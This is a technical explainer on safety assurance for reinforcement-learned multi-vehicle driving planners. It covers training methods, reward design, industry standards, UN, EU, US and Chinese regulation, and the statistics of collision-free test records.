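# Safety assurance for learned multi-vehicle motion planning

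## What a learned multi-vehicle planner is and how it is trained

A learned multi-vehicle planner is a neural network that plans the motion of vehicles that share a road and affect one another. It takes a description of a vehicle's surroundings and outputs that vehicle's next speed and steering angle, or a short path to follow. Developers usually train such networks in simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a numerical reward scores each outcome. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that an outsider can check, that the trained network is safe enough for a stated use. This is difficult because engineers specify the reward and the simulated world but not the driving rules, which end up implicit in the network's weights.

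### Where planning sits, and why other vehicles change it

In an automated vehicle, software fuses data from satellite positioning, cameras, radar and lidar, a planning module decides what to do, and controllers for steering and powertrain carry out the decision (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2023, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*). *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into route planning (which roads to take), behaviour planning (whether to follow, change lanes or yield) and trajectory planning (where exactly the car will be over the next few seconds). It reports that developers have mostly used learning in the upper levels and conventional methods below them as a safety layer. Multi-agent researchers often go further and have the network choose speed and steering directly.

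A learned multi-vehicle planner usually receives a list of objects and lane positions as input. Camera images are introduced later, if at all. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), for example, trains a policy on object lists, then uses it to teach a second policy that works from images. Any safety argument about a planner that uses object lists assumes the list is correct.

A car waiting to enter a roundabout should go if the circulating car slows down and stay put if it holds its speed, but the circulating car's best action also depends on what the waiting car does. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) uses a harder example, the double merge, in which cars reach a shared stretch of road from both sides and many need to cross to the other side before it ends. A planner has to yield sometimes to avoid a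 collision, but if it always yields it may never get across. The standard single-agent model, in which each action leads to outcomes with fixed probabilities, fits this problem badly because the outcomes also depend on the decisions of others.

Who those decision-makers are greatly affects what anyone can prove. In a connected fleet, every vehicle is automated and shares its state and intended route by radio. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) assume such a fleet in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, with cars that cooperate and radio links that never fail or lag. Under these assumptions, each car can compute where its neighbours would stop if they braked.

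A single learned car in mixed traffic has much less information to use. Han and Miao (2020), in *Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Feedback Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train one car that uses whatever its neighbours broadcast, but they treat all other vehicles as part of the environment. Those vehicles follow the simulator's rules, and training fits the car's policy to those rules.

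Commercial deployment would probably put many copies of one policy on the road with people. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) train 32 copies of a policy together on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and aim eventually to put the policy in a real car there, among human drivers. But according to *SPACeR* (2025), policies trained only to maximise reward can drift away from human behaviour and become unable to coordinate safely with people.

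### Sixteen cars at a roundabout

The connected fleet is the simplest setting. Xu and colleagues, for example, simulate 16 connected cars at a real roundabout, Neuweiler in Aachen, Germany, with no traffic signals. Each car is 4.6 metres long and 2 metres wide, follows a random route from an entry to an exit, and starts a new route on arrival. The policy picks a target speed and a target steering angle for each car ten times a second. A conversion step turns these into an acceleration between −6 and +3 m/s² and a steering rate of at most 1 radian per second. The speed limit is 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. At that speed, a car travels 1.4 metres between decisions and needs 2.3 seconds and about 16 metres to stop under full braking.

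The cars move according to the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that each wheel rolls where it points without sliding. A car's state consists of its position $(p_x, p_y)$, heading $\psi$, speed $v$ and steering angle $\delta$. The controls are the acceleration $a$ and the steering rate $\omega$. With $\ell_{wb}$ for the distance between the axles (2.7 m) and $\ell_r$ for the distance from the rear axle to the car's centre (1.35 m), the first formula gives an angle $\beta$:

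$$\beta = \arctan\left(\frac{\ell_r}{\ell_{wb}}\tan\delta\right)$$

This angle is the difference between the direction the car points and the direction its centre moves. The centre moves in the direction $\psi+\beta$, so $dp_x/dt = v\cos(\psi+\beta)$ along one axis of the map and $dp_y/dt = v\sin(\psi+\beta)$ along the other. The heading turns at the rate $d\psi/dt = (v/\ell_r)\sin\beta$, so a faster car turns more quickly at the same steering angle. The two controls are the acceleration, which changes the speed, $dv/dt = a$, and the steering rate, which changes the steering angle, $d\delta/dt = \omega$.

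The simulator solves these equations in steps of 0.1 seconds, using the speed and steering angle at the start of each step. A braking command therefore lowers the car's speed at the next step but does not affect its position until the step after that.

The model does not include tyre grip, so a steering angle of 15 degrees produces a circle of about 10 metres' radius at any speed. At 50 km/h, that circle would require a sideways acceleration of almost twice gravity, which ordinary tyres cannot supply. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, simulated cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds. The researchers then added a friction limit, so that a car entering a bend too fast runs wide.

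### Driving as a Markov game

Xu, Hu and Alrifaee (2024), in *SigmaRL*, the software framework in which the roundabout runs, write the driving problem as a partially observable Markov game. Its parts are:

- a set of agents $1, \dots, N$, here the 16 cars;
- a state $s$, which holds the positions, headings, speeds and steering angles of all of them;
- an action $a^i$ for each agent, here a target speed and steering angle;
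- an observation $o^i$ for each agent, usually only part of the state;
- a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state and observations from the current state and the actions of all agents together;
- a reward $R^i$ for each agent at each step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy $\pi^i$ maps an observation to a probability distribution over actions. Training looks for policies with a high expected discounted reward,

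$$J^i(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^N) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R^i_t\right].$$

All $N$ policies appear on the left-hand side, although car $i$ controls only one of them. A policy may score well with one set of other cars' policies and badly with another, so game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no car can improve its score by changing only its own policy.

In *SigmaRL*, each car's observation contains only 32 numbers. Four give the car's speed and its distances to the lane's centre line and two boundaries, and six give three points on the path ahead. The remaining 22 describe two surrounding vehicles, with eleven numbers each for the coordinates of four corners, a velocity and a distance. On a roundabout with 16 cars, a policy with these inputs would have no information about 13 of them.

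Rewards can be common to all agents, opposed, or mixed. Hua and colleagues find that most studies of connected vehicles focus on the cooperative case. The cars' interests overlap only partly at the roundabout, where each car is rewarded for its own progress along its route and for reaching its exit, and penalized for collisions and deadlocks.

### One round of training

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) describes the algorithm that trains the roundabout cars, a multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) called MAPPO. It uses two networks: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates the discounted reward to expect from a given situation. The critic is used only to help train the actor.

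A round begins with a rollout, in which the program runs 32 copies of the roundabout in parallel for 128 steps, or 12.8 simulated seconds. At every step, the actor turns each car's observation into a probability distribution over actions. The program picks an action at random from this distribution, so that the cars try things they would not otherwise do. One rollout yields 32 × 128 × 16 = 65,536 decisions, each stored with its observation and reward.

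Next the program scores those decisions. For each step it computes how far the outcome departed from the critic's estimate $V$, and then adds up the later departures with shrinking weights:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),\qquad A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The result $A_t$ is the advantage, which is positive if things went better than the critic predicted. Xu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 and $\lambda$ to 0.9, so a departure from the critic's prediction two seconds later counts only about a tenth as much as an immediate one. The critic's estimates have to account for consequences further ahead.

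The update then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a stored action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The actor's weights move so as to increase the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.15$, the objective offers no further gain once a good action has become 15 percent more likely. A small bonus for randomness keeps the policy from settling too early, and training also adjusts the critic's weights to reduce its squared prediction error. After five passes over the batch, the program discards the data and starts a new rollout. It does this 500 times, for a total of 33 million decisions and about 57 hours of simulated traffic.

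Small updates matter more here than with a single learner, because each car's surroundings change whenever the other cars' policies change. In combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, Yu and colleagues got worse policies from fifteen passes over each batch of data than from five or ten, and they suspect these changes are the reason. Their test games used one reward for the whole team and a fixed set of moves. Cars with continuous controls and separate rewards are a different problem, so the study's settings are only a starting point for driving.

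All 16 cars use the same actor network, an arrangement called parameter sharing. Each car's experience improves that network, and the cars still behave differently because their observations differ. However, any weakness in the network is present in every car at once. During training, the critic receives information about all the cars, which makes its estimates more accurate. The critic isn't needed on the road, where each car drives on its own observation. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

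The roundabout training is also self-play, since copies of the policy control all the other cars. *TerraZero* (2026) uses the term for training against copies of the current policy or earlier versions of it. Self-play is attractive because it creates an automatic curriculum, in which the surrounding traffic improves as the policy does. In an older variant, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divided the cars into two groups and trained one group's policy while holding the other's fixed, alternating the roles for ten rounds.

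Identical copies of a policy produce monotonous traffic, so Sisask and colleagues draw the weights of most reward terms at random for each car and feed them to the policy as inputs. Some of the resulting simulated drivers prioritize avoiding collisions above all else, and others nearly ignore collisions. The simulated pedestrians walk along fixed paths and never react. *SHRED* (2026) extends self-play to pedestrians and cyclists, and gives each type its own way of moving and its own rewards. Gigaflow, an influential self-play system, accumulated 1.6 billion simulated kilometres of experience in ten days, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026).

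### Why a collision penalty does not exclude collisions

Every reward described so far includes a penalty for crashing, but this does not guarantee that training will eliminate crashes. The algorithm maximises average reward, so gains elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. In the Tartu simulator, a car receives 0.25 for each waypoint, and waypoints are about five seconds apart. At the highest penalty setting, a collision at 10 m/s subtracts 2, which equals the reward for eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of progress. The crash also ends the run, so the car loses any reward it would have received afterwards.

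Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, offer a way to read off the risk that a reward function accepts. They compare a car that stays parked with one that either completes its trip or crashes halfway, and ask at what chance of success $p$ the two score the same:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose that staying parked scores 0, a completed 10-kilometre trip scores 1 and a crash scores −9. Driving and parking tie when the probability of completing the trip is $p = 0.9$, so the reward function favours driving even with a crash on almost one trip in ten. For it to favour driving only when crashes are rarer than one per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be about 100,000. Knox and colleagues could check nine published reward functions this way, including one written for a racing game. Seven scored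 a trip that ends in a crash halfway above staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would favour driving at crash rates up to 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

Raising the penalty for accidents also raises the variance of the reward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider an accident with probability $p$ per manoeuvre and penalty $r$, with all other outcomes scoring between −1 and 1. The accident contributes only $-pr$ to the average reward, so $r$ must be much larger than $1/p$ to matter. The variance of the total reward then grows roughly as $pr^2$, which exceeds $r$, and the estimates that guide the updates become too noisy to be useful. At a target rate of one accident per billion manoeuvres, the simulator would also have to run about a billion manoeuvres to produce one accident. By comparison, the whole roundabout training contains 256,000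 stretches of driving, each 12.8 seconds long.

This argument is strongest when the reward responds only to actual crashes, as many rewards do. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a flat crash penalty is the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed, and that a near miss incurs no penalty at all. More informative rewards help considerably. Xu and colleagues compared a common heuristic, which penalises short times to collision, with a reward that penalises any action after which braking to a standstill would no longer keep the cars clear of each other and of the lane boundaries. On the maps used for training, collisions, including contact with lane boundaries, fell from 0.86 per kilometre with the heuristic to 0.05 with the second reward, which is still one every 20 kilometres. On a map not used for training, the second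 reward still left 0.59 collisions per kilometre.

A penalty also covers only what its code measures. Sisask and colleagues penalised crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. They inspected 110 red-light violations in a separate simulator and found that about 16 percent came from cars that had swung into the oncoming lane to get round the line. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, as well as Han and Miao, conclude that safety limits have to come from outside the reward, from a component that constrains what the learned part may do.

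### Convergence, performance and safety

Claims about these systems often conflate convergence, performance and safety, which each need separate evidence. Convergence is about whether the policies stop changing during training, and whether they settle at a meaningful point, such as an equilibrium. Performance is about averages like speed, travel time and the number of cars that get through. Safety is about whether the cars stay out of certain states, including states so rare that they barely affect any average.

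The experiments show that a planner's collision rate can be a poor guide to how well it keeps traffic moving, and vice versa. In the *SigmaRL* tests on a motorway on-ramp, one variant collided in 0.03 percent of time steps, compared with 0.09 percent for the full design, but only because it hardly moved, travelling at 0.06 m/s instead of 0.69. The two rewards that Xu and colleagues compared produced almost the same traffic flow on the training maps, with 1.08 and 1.05 cars per second reaching their exits, but one set of policies crashed 17 times as often as the other. Convergence doesn't guarantee safety either, because training can settle on a policy that still crashes occasionally if the reward for saving time outweighs the penalty for crashing.

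## What standards and regulators require a developer to show

Most of the main industry standards and UN, European and American rules on automated driving rely on a safety case. A briefing by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), defines this as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a developer might claim that the planner yields correctly at roundabouts, present test results as evidence, and explain why those results support the claim. The standards and rules do not require a mathematical proof of safety or evidence that training converged. They also set no failure rate that a learned planner must meet, although the European Union suggests one.

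### From "safe" to a testable claim

Nobody can test the bare statement that a planner is safe. A testable version has to specify the harm, its highest acceptable rate, the operational design domain (the roads, weather and speeds the system is meant for), the assumptions about other road users, and the developer's confidence. For the 16 connected cars at the Neuweiler roundabout, it could read:

> The planner causes at most one injury collision per ten million vehicle-hours on this roundabout in daylight and dry weather, at speeds up to 50 km/h, if all vehicles are connected and every radio message arrives within 0.1 seconds. The evidence supports this with 95 percent confidence.

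In symbols, let $\lambda_H(D,A)$ be the expected number of harms of type $H$ per vehicle-hour in the domain $D$ while the assumptions $A$ hold. The developer claims that

$$\lambda_H(D,A) \le \lambda^*$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the highest acceptable rate. The 95 percent means that the developer's method would approve a planner that breaks the limit at most 5 percent of the time, and it largely determines how much test driving the claim needs.

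A collision rate depends on what counts as a collision and whether the rate is per hour or per kilometre. Xu and colleagues counted contact with a lane boundary as a collision, so their rates are not comparable with a limit on deaths or injuries. One death per ten million hours is one per 300 million kilometres at an average of 30 km/h, but one per billion kilometres at 100 km/h. A planner that barely moves its vehicles will therefore look safer per hour than per kilometre.

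The assumptions are the easiest part to neglect. If they fail for a share $q$ of the operating time, the overall rate is

$$\lambda = (1-q)\,\lambda_A + q\,\lambda_{\text{not }A}.$$

Suppose the radio drops out for one second in every hour ($q = 1/3600$). Suppose also that the cars have one injury collision per 1,000 hours of driving without radio. The dropouts alone then contribute $2.8\times10^{-7}$ injury collisions per hour, almost three times the limit in the example, even if the planner never collides while the radio works. A developer therefore needs evidence about how often each assumption fails and how the cars behave when it fails.

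### What the industry standards cover

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily someone could still prevent the harm. The ratings give an integrity level from A to D. At level D, the standard offers a target of fewer than $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour from random hardware faults, such as a memory cell that flips. It has no such figure for software, which doesn't wear out, and instead requires a disciplined process of specification, review and testing.

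This process works poorly for a neural network because engineers can't trace a requirement like "yield to circulating traffic" to particular weights. ISO 26262 also covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a memory fault that changes a weight and makes the car swerve. It therefore leaves out the most typical failure of a learned planner, in which the network computes exactly what it learned and the car pulls out in front of another.

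ISO 21448 (2022) covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise because a working system isn't good enough for the situation, or because people foreseeably misuse it. In *SigmaRL*, for example, each car observes only two surrounding vehicles, so a third car on a collision course could cause a crash even if every component works. The developer looks for such triggering conditions, changes the design to deal with the known ones, and tests for unknown ones. The standard doesn't set numerical limits, so the developer also chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of injury crashes, and derives a validation target from it, such as a number of test hours.

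ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts the two older standards to components that contain AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, control over the data used to train and test it, an argument that its remaining errors are acceptable, and monitoring after release. A planner trained by self-play has no fixed dataset, so a developer would have to justify the reward and the simulator instead, including how simulated pedestrians and drivers behave.

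Two further documents cover the whole automated driving system. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and testing vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 of the usual automation scale. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions but a person must take over on request, while a Level 4 car needs no such person within the conditions it was designed for. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, lists topics that the safety case must cover unless it explains why they don't apply. The standard calls for independent assessment but doesn't set a required test mileage or pass mark.

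These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but they influence what regulators accept. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade association, wants regulators to accept compliance with standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 where those standards overlap with new legal requirements.

### The UN regulation

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules come in two parallel texts, one for each of two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a second group of countries, including the United States.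 Each country in this second group then begins its own process to bring all or part of the text into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation takes effect in late January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object.

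The UN regulation on automated driving systems covers Level 3 and above. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that it requires a safety case in place of fixed test procedures. The draft global text, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes it, requires a system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, another law firm's summary, gives the same criterion for Regulation No. 185 and adds that the system must not create unreasonable risk for occupants or other road users.

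Draft guidance summarised in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lets manufacturers choose how to define the careful driver. They should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and the guidance doesn't presume that any one approach is better. One option is a reference driver, a simple model of human reactions like the one in UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping. That model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive that a car is cutting in, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach a full deceleration of 0.774 times gravity.

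If the gap to the other car is closing at 10 m/s, the model driver loses about 21 metres of it before the two speeds match. A planner that hits a car cutting in 30 metres ahead at that closing speed has therefore done worse than the model driver. If the car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the model driver would crash too.

The draft also requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls this unachievable because sensors get blocked and other people behave unpredictably. The requirement may be less strict in practice than its wording suggests. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a proposal for the guidance under which a collision during the manufacturer's road tests would lead to a root-cause analysis. If the system contributed to the crash, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had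 dealt with the causes.

Approval thus depends on the quality of the whole file. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Sidley notes that authorities would judge whether a simulation is suitable evidence and could require demonstrations, audits or further tests.

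Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* reports a provision barring systems from relying on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. A planning network trained in simulation should satisfy this provision if its weights then stay fixed. The authority judges how the fixed network drives, whether or not training reached an equilibrium. A developer could still offer a convergence result or a proof as evidence, but would have to explain which claim about road safety it supports.

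This flexibility makes it harder to know when a developer has shown enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that manufacturers must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many scenarios are enough, and that no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases in the depth the text envisages. Its members would bear the cost of compliance, so it has an interest in lighter rules. But scenario coverage is hard to demonstrate. The draft guidance on coverage that GlobalAutoRegs summarises lists several factors to consider, including the operating environment and the type of scenario, and concedes that no single factor can robustly document coverage.

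### Numbers in European law

The EU has had binding rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or as automated valets in car parks. A small-series scheme limits most of them to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* made unlimited production possible, but only for valet parking.

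The 2022 regulation comes closest to setting a legal failure rate. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, using accident data where available, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that this leaves no unreasonable risk.

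For a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day (3.65 million hours a year in total), this rate corresponds to about one death every three years. The rate applies to the whole automated driving system, so a developer has to divide it between perception, planning, braking and everything else that can fail, which leaves a smaller share for the planner.

The regulation is also unusually specific about what a planner may expect of other drivers. When an automated car turns across traffic that has priority, that traffic should ideally not have to slow down. If dense traffic makes this impractical, the automated car must still leave enough time for the other driver to react for $\rho = 1.5$ seconds and then brake at no more than $\beta = 3$ m/s². A car that approaches at speed $v$ and has to stop before the crossing point covers $v\rho$ while its driver reacts and $v^2/(2\beta)$ while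 braking. Dividing the total by $v$ gives the time it must have in hand:

$$T = \rho + \frac{v}{2\beta}$$

At 50 km/h this is 3.8 seconds, or 53 metres. The simulated roundabout cars can stop from that speed in 16 metres, because they brake twice as hard and have no human reaction time. A planner trained only among such cars could learn to accept gaps far too short for human drivers. Manufacturers may use values other than the regulation's, but they must document them, show that they leave no unreasonable risk, and support them with data from vehicles in service. IEEE 2846, a standard on assumptions for safety models, addresses the same problem more generally.

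The European Commission's 2026 rules for valet parking are stricter. The system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path ahead, and it may not exceed 30 km/h. The rules still require test scenarios but no proof. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, and the tests include small objects placed behind curves and on ramps.

### The United States and China

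American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the federal government doesn't approve designs before sale. By law, those standards must be objective and measurable, and none yet covers how an automated vehicle drives. NHTSA wrote in a January 2025 proposal, quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, that the "data, methods, and metrics" for such a standard did not yet exist.

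In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that NHTSA was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The agency scheduled the first step, an advance notice that invites comments, for October 2026. It expects eventually to define driving competencies and assess them with objective, repeatable tests, which would be closer to a driving test than to a safety case. NHTSA would still have to issue a formal proposal and a final rule before any requirement became binding.

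The more visible American proposals of 2026 concern equipment. One would drop the requirement for a brake pedal in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, describes another that would set new equipment specifications for vehicles that only an automated system can drive. Neither proposal would settle whether a planner is safe. For now, developers face differing state laws on driving behaviour and must report certain crashes to NHTSA.

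China is preparing a mandatory national standard for Levels 3 and 4. Its representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the standard builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard is therefore likely to require a safety case, probably with more prescribed tests than the UN version.

### Three criteria for "safe enough"

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) write that lawmakers can make safety law concrete by prescribing metrics and checklists or by defining "safety" and "risk" precisely. The UN and the EU have mostly done the latter, so the wording of the safety criterion matters a lot.

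"No unreasonable risk" is the broadest requirement. In ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the given context. Under this definition, people can object to who bears a risk as well as to its size, but engineers have nothing to measure. The European Commission's regulation defines unreasonable risk more narrowly, as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This replaces the moral judgement with a comparison, but the regulation doesn't specify how well the human drives.

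"Better than the average driver" is easier to check against accident statistics, but it is a low standard. Suppose drunk, exhausted or reckless people do a tenth of all driving and crash ten times as often as careful people. The average crash rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the careful rate, so a planner that matches the average crashes nearly twice as often as a careful driver. An average can also hide a shift in who gets hurt. If a planner cut deaths among car occupants from 70 to 40 but raised deaths among cyclists from 10 to 20, total deaths would fall by a quarter, but many people would still call the extra risk to cyclists unreasonable.

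The criterion "as good as a competent and careful driver" removes the worst drivers from the comparison. It also lets an assessor judge single situations, such as the car cutting in, without waiting for accident statistics. But a human may be the wrong benchmark for a machine. A planner that started to brake after 0.3 seconds could avoid the crash at 15 metres that the reference driver could not, yet it would still meet the criterion if it crashed. The criterion also does little to measure how often a planner gets into difficult situations. A planner that constantly prompts other cars to cut in could match the reference driver every time and still have more crashes.

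The UN's two tests, comparison with a careful driver and the absence of unreasonable risk, are stronger together than either is alone. A developer can compare the system with a careful driver in individual scenarios, and use overall crash rates, broken down by type of victim, to judge whether the remaining risk is reasonable.

### One vehicle at a time

None of these rules treats several interacting automated vehicles as one system to approve. Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of motor vehicles with regard to their automated driving systems, so an applicant submits a vehicle type and its software. Other automated vehicles appear only as traffic. In the European valet parking rules, for instance, the moving objects that a car must avoid may include "another manually driven or fully automated vehicle". The right-of-way tests involve one other vehicle, which arrives at a junction at about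 the same time.

Communication between vehicles gets even less attention. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group lists connectivity as a subject that the first version of the UN rules doesn't address. The EU's 2022 regulation omits a common data format for platoons that mix brands, because standardisation was still under way. The EU rules do include connectivity problems and miscommunication among the critical scenarios, and they require a valet parking system that relies on outside information to ensure that the information is available and secure. These provisions protect a car against bad data, but they don't establish that two cars will interpret the data they share in compatible ways.

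This matters most for a connected fleet. At the roundabout, each car's safety depends on its neighbours braking as it expects. A manufacturer that supplies all the cars can include that expectation in its safety case and test it. With two manufacturers, each could get approval with false assumptions about the other, because neither safety case has to include the other's planner.

The draft UN rules forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, but the draft guidance accepts normal interactions in which others have to adapt their speed, such as when a vehicle joins from an on-ramp. Testing automated cars separately may not reveal deadlock, because two cars that each look cautious in their own tests may still block a junction by waiting for each other.

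A fatality rate per vehicle-hour also doesn't show whether crashes happen together. If 1,000 cars run the same network, they could all fail on a new road layout the day it opens, while the long-run average stays within the limit. The rules give little guidance on how to define a claim about the fleet, so a developer who wants to make one has to specify how many automated vehicles may meet, which software they run and what happens when their plans conflict.

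## How much a collision-free test record proves

A test without collisions puts an upper limit on a planner's collision rate, and that limit shrinks only in proportion to the amount of testing. A planner could complete a few hundred simulated manoeuvres without a collision and still crash every few weeks in daily use. Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough to support a strong conclusion about serious injuries, but not about deaths, and that conclusion covers only Waymo's system. Simulations that make dangerous situations more common can shorten the testing, but only if the tester knows how often those situations occur in real traffic.

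### The limit after zero failures

Suppose a planner fails with probability $p$ in each trial, such as one merge onto a motorway. It then gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester can rule out every $p$ that would give a clean record less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value left satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

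The 3 is $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$, rounded. For 99 percent confidence it becomes 4.6. The true rate may be much lower than $3/n$, or even zero, but the test alone can't show this. The rule also works for distance or time. If collisions happen at random at a rate $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of none in $d$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda d}$, and the upper limit on $\lambda$ is $3/d$.

*Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) reports no collisions in 500 simulated merges. At 95 percent confidence, that result is consistent with a collision rate of up to about 3/500, or 0.6 percent per merge. At that rate, a commuter who merges ten times a day would crash about once every 17 days.

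Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles at the Neuweiler roundabout with simulated connected ones, which covered a total of 115 km without a collision. With 95 percent confidence, this record shows only that the collision rate is below 3/115 per kilometre, or one collision every 38 km. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American car insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that human drivers in four American urban areas were in about one police-reported crash per 400,000 km. To show with 95 percent confidence that their rate is no higher, the simulated cars would have to drive about 1.2 million km without such a crash, roughly 10,000 times as far as they did. Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for their planner's safety, which is separate evidence.

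Deaths are much rarer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the best-known version of this calculation in 2016. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles.}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover this distance. Showing that a system meets the European Union's indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour would similarly require 30 million hours without a death, or about eight years for 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day.

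These totals assume no failures. The 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two, and 7.8 after three. A single death would therefore raise the required distance from 275 million to 435 million miles.

A good planner can also fail such a test by bad luck. One that is exactly as safe as the human benchmark has a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If it is twice as safe, the chance is 22 percent, and if it is ten times as safe, 74 percent. A planner therefore has to be much safer than the benchmark to be likely to pass a test of this length.

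### When the rule fails

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the test conditions match those of actual use, and that the system doesn't change. Learned planners can easily violate all three assumptions.

Replaying one merge 500 times with a planner that always reacts in the same way counts as a single trial. Similarly, Xu and colleagues took the 115 km from 112 stretches of recorded traffic and apparently ran ten policies through the same stretches, so adding up the policies' distances to claim 1,150 km would overstate the evidence. On real roads, cars with the same software can fail together. Zipper (2026) recounts in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that when a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at once and blocked major junctions.

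In the 500 collision-free merges, the other cars either used the learned policy themselves or followed a standard model of how drivers keep their distance. When Yan and Liu instead made those cars hold a constant speed whatever happened, the planner collided in 3.1 percent of merges, about five times the 0.6 percent limit from the earlier tests. That limit was valid for traffic that reacts, but not for distracted or stubborn drivers.

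Any retraining or software update changes the system, so strictly speaking the count of collision-free merges starts again. Choosing the best of several planners also makes a collision-free record weaker evidence. If a developer tests ten planners that each collide in 0.6 percent of merges, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one completes 500 merges without a collision. The developer would have to test the chosen planner again on new merges before applying the rule.

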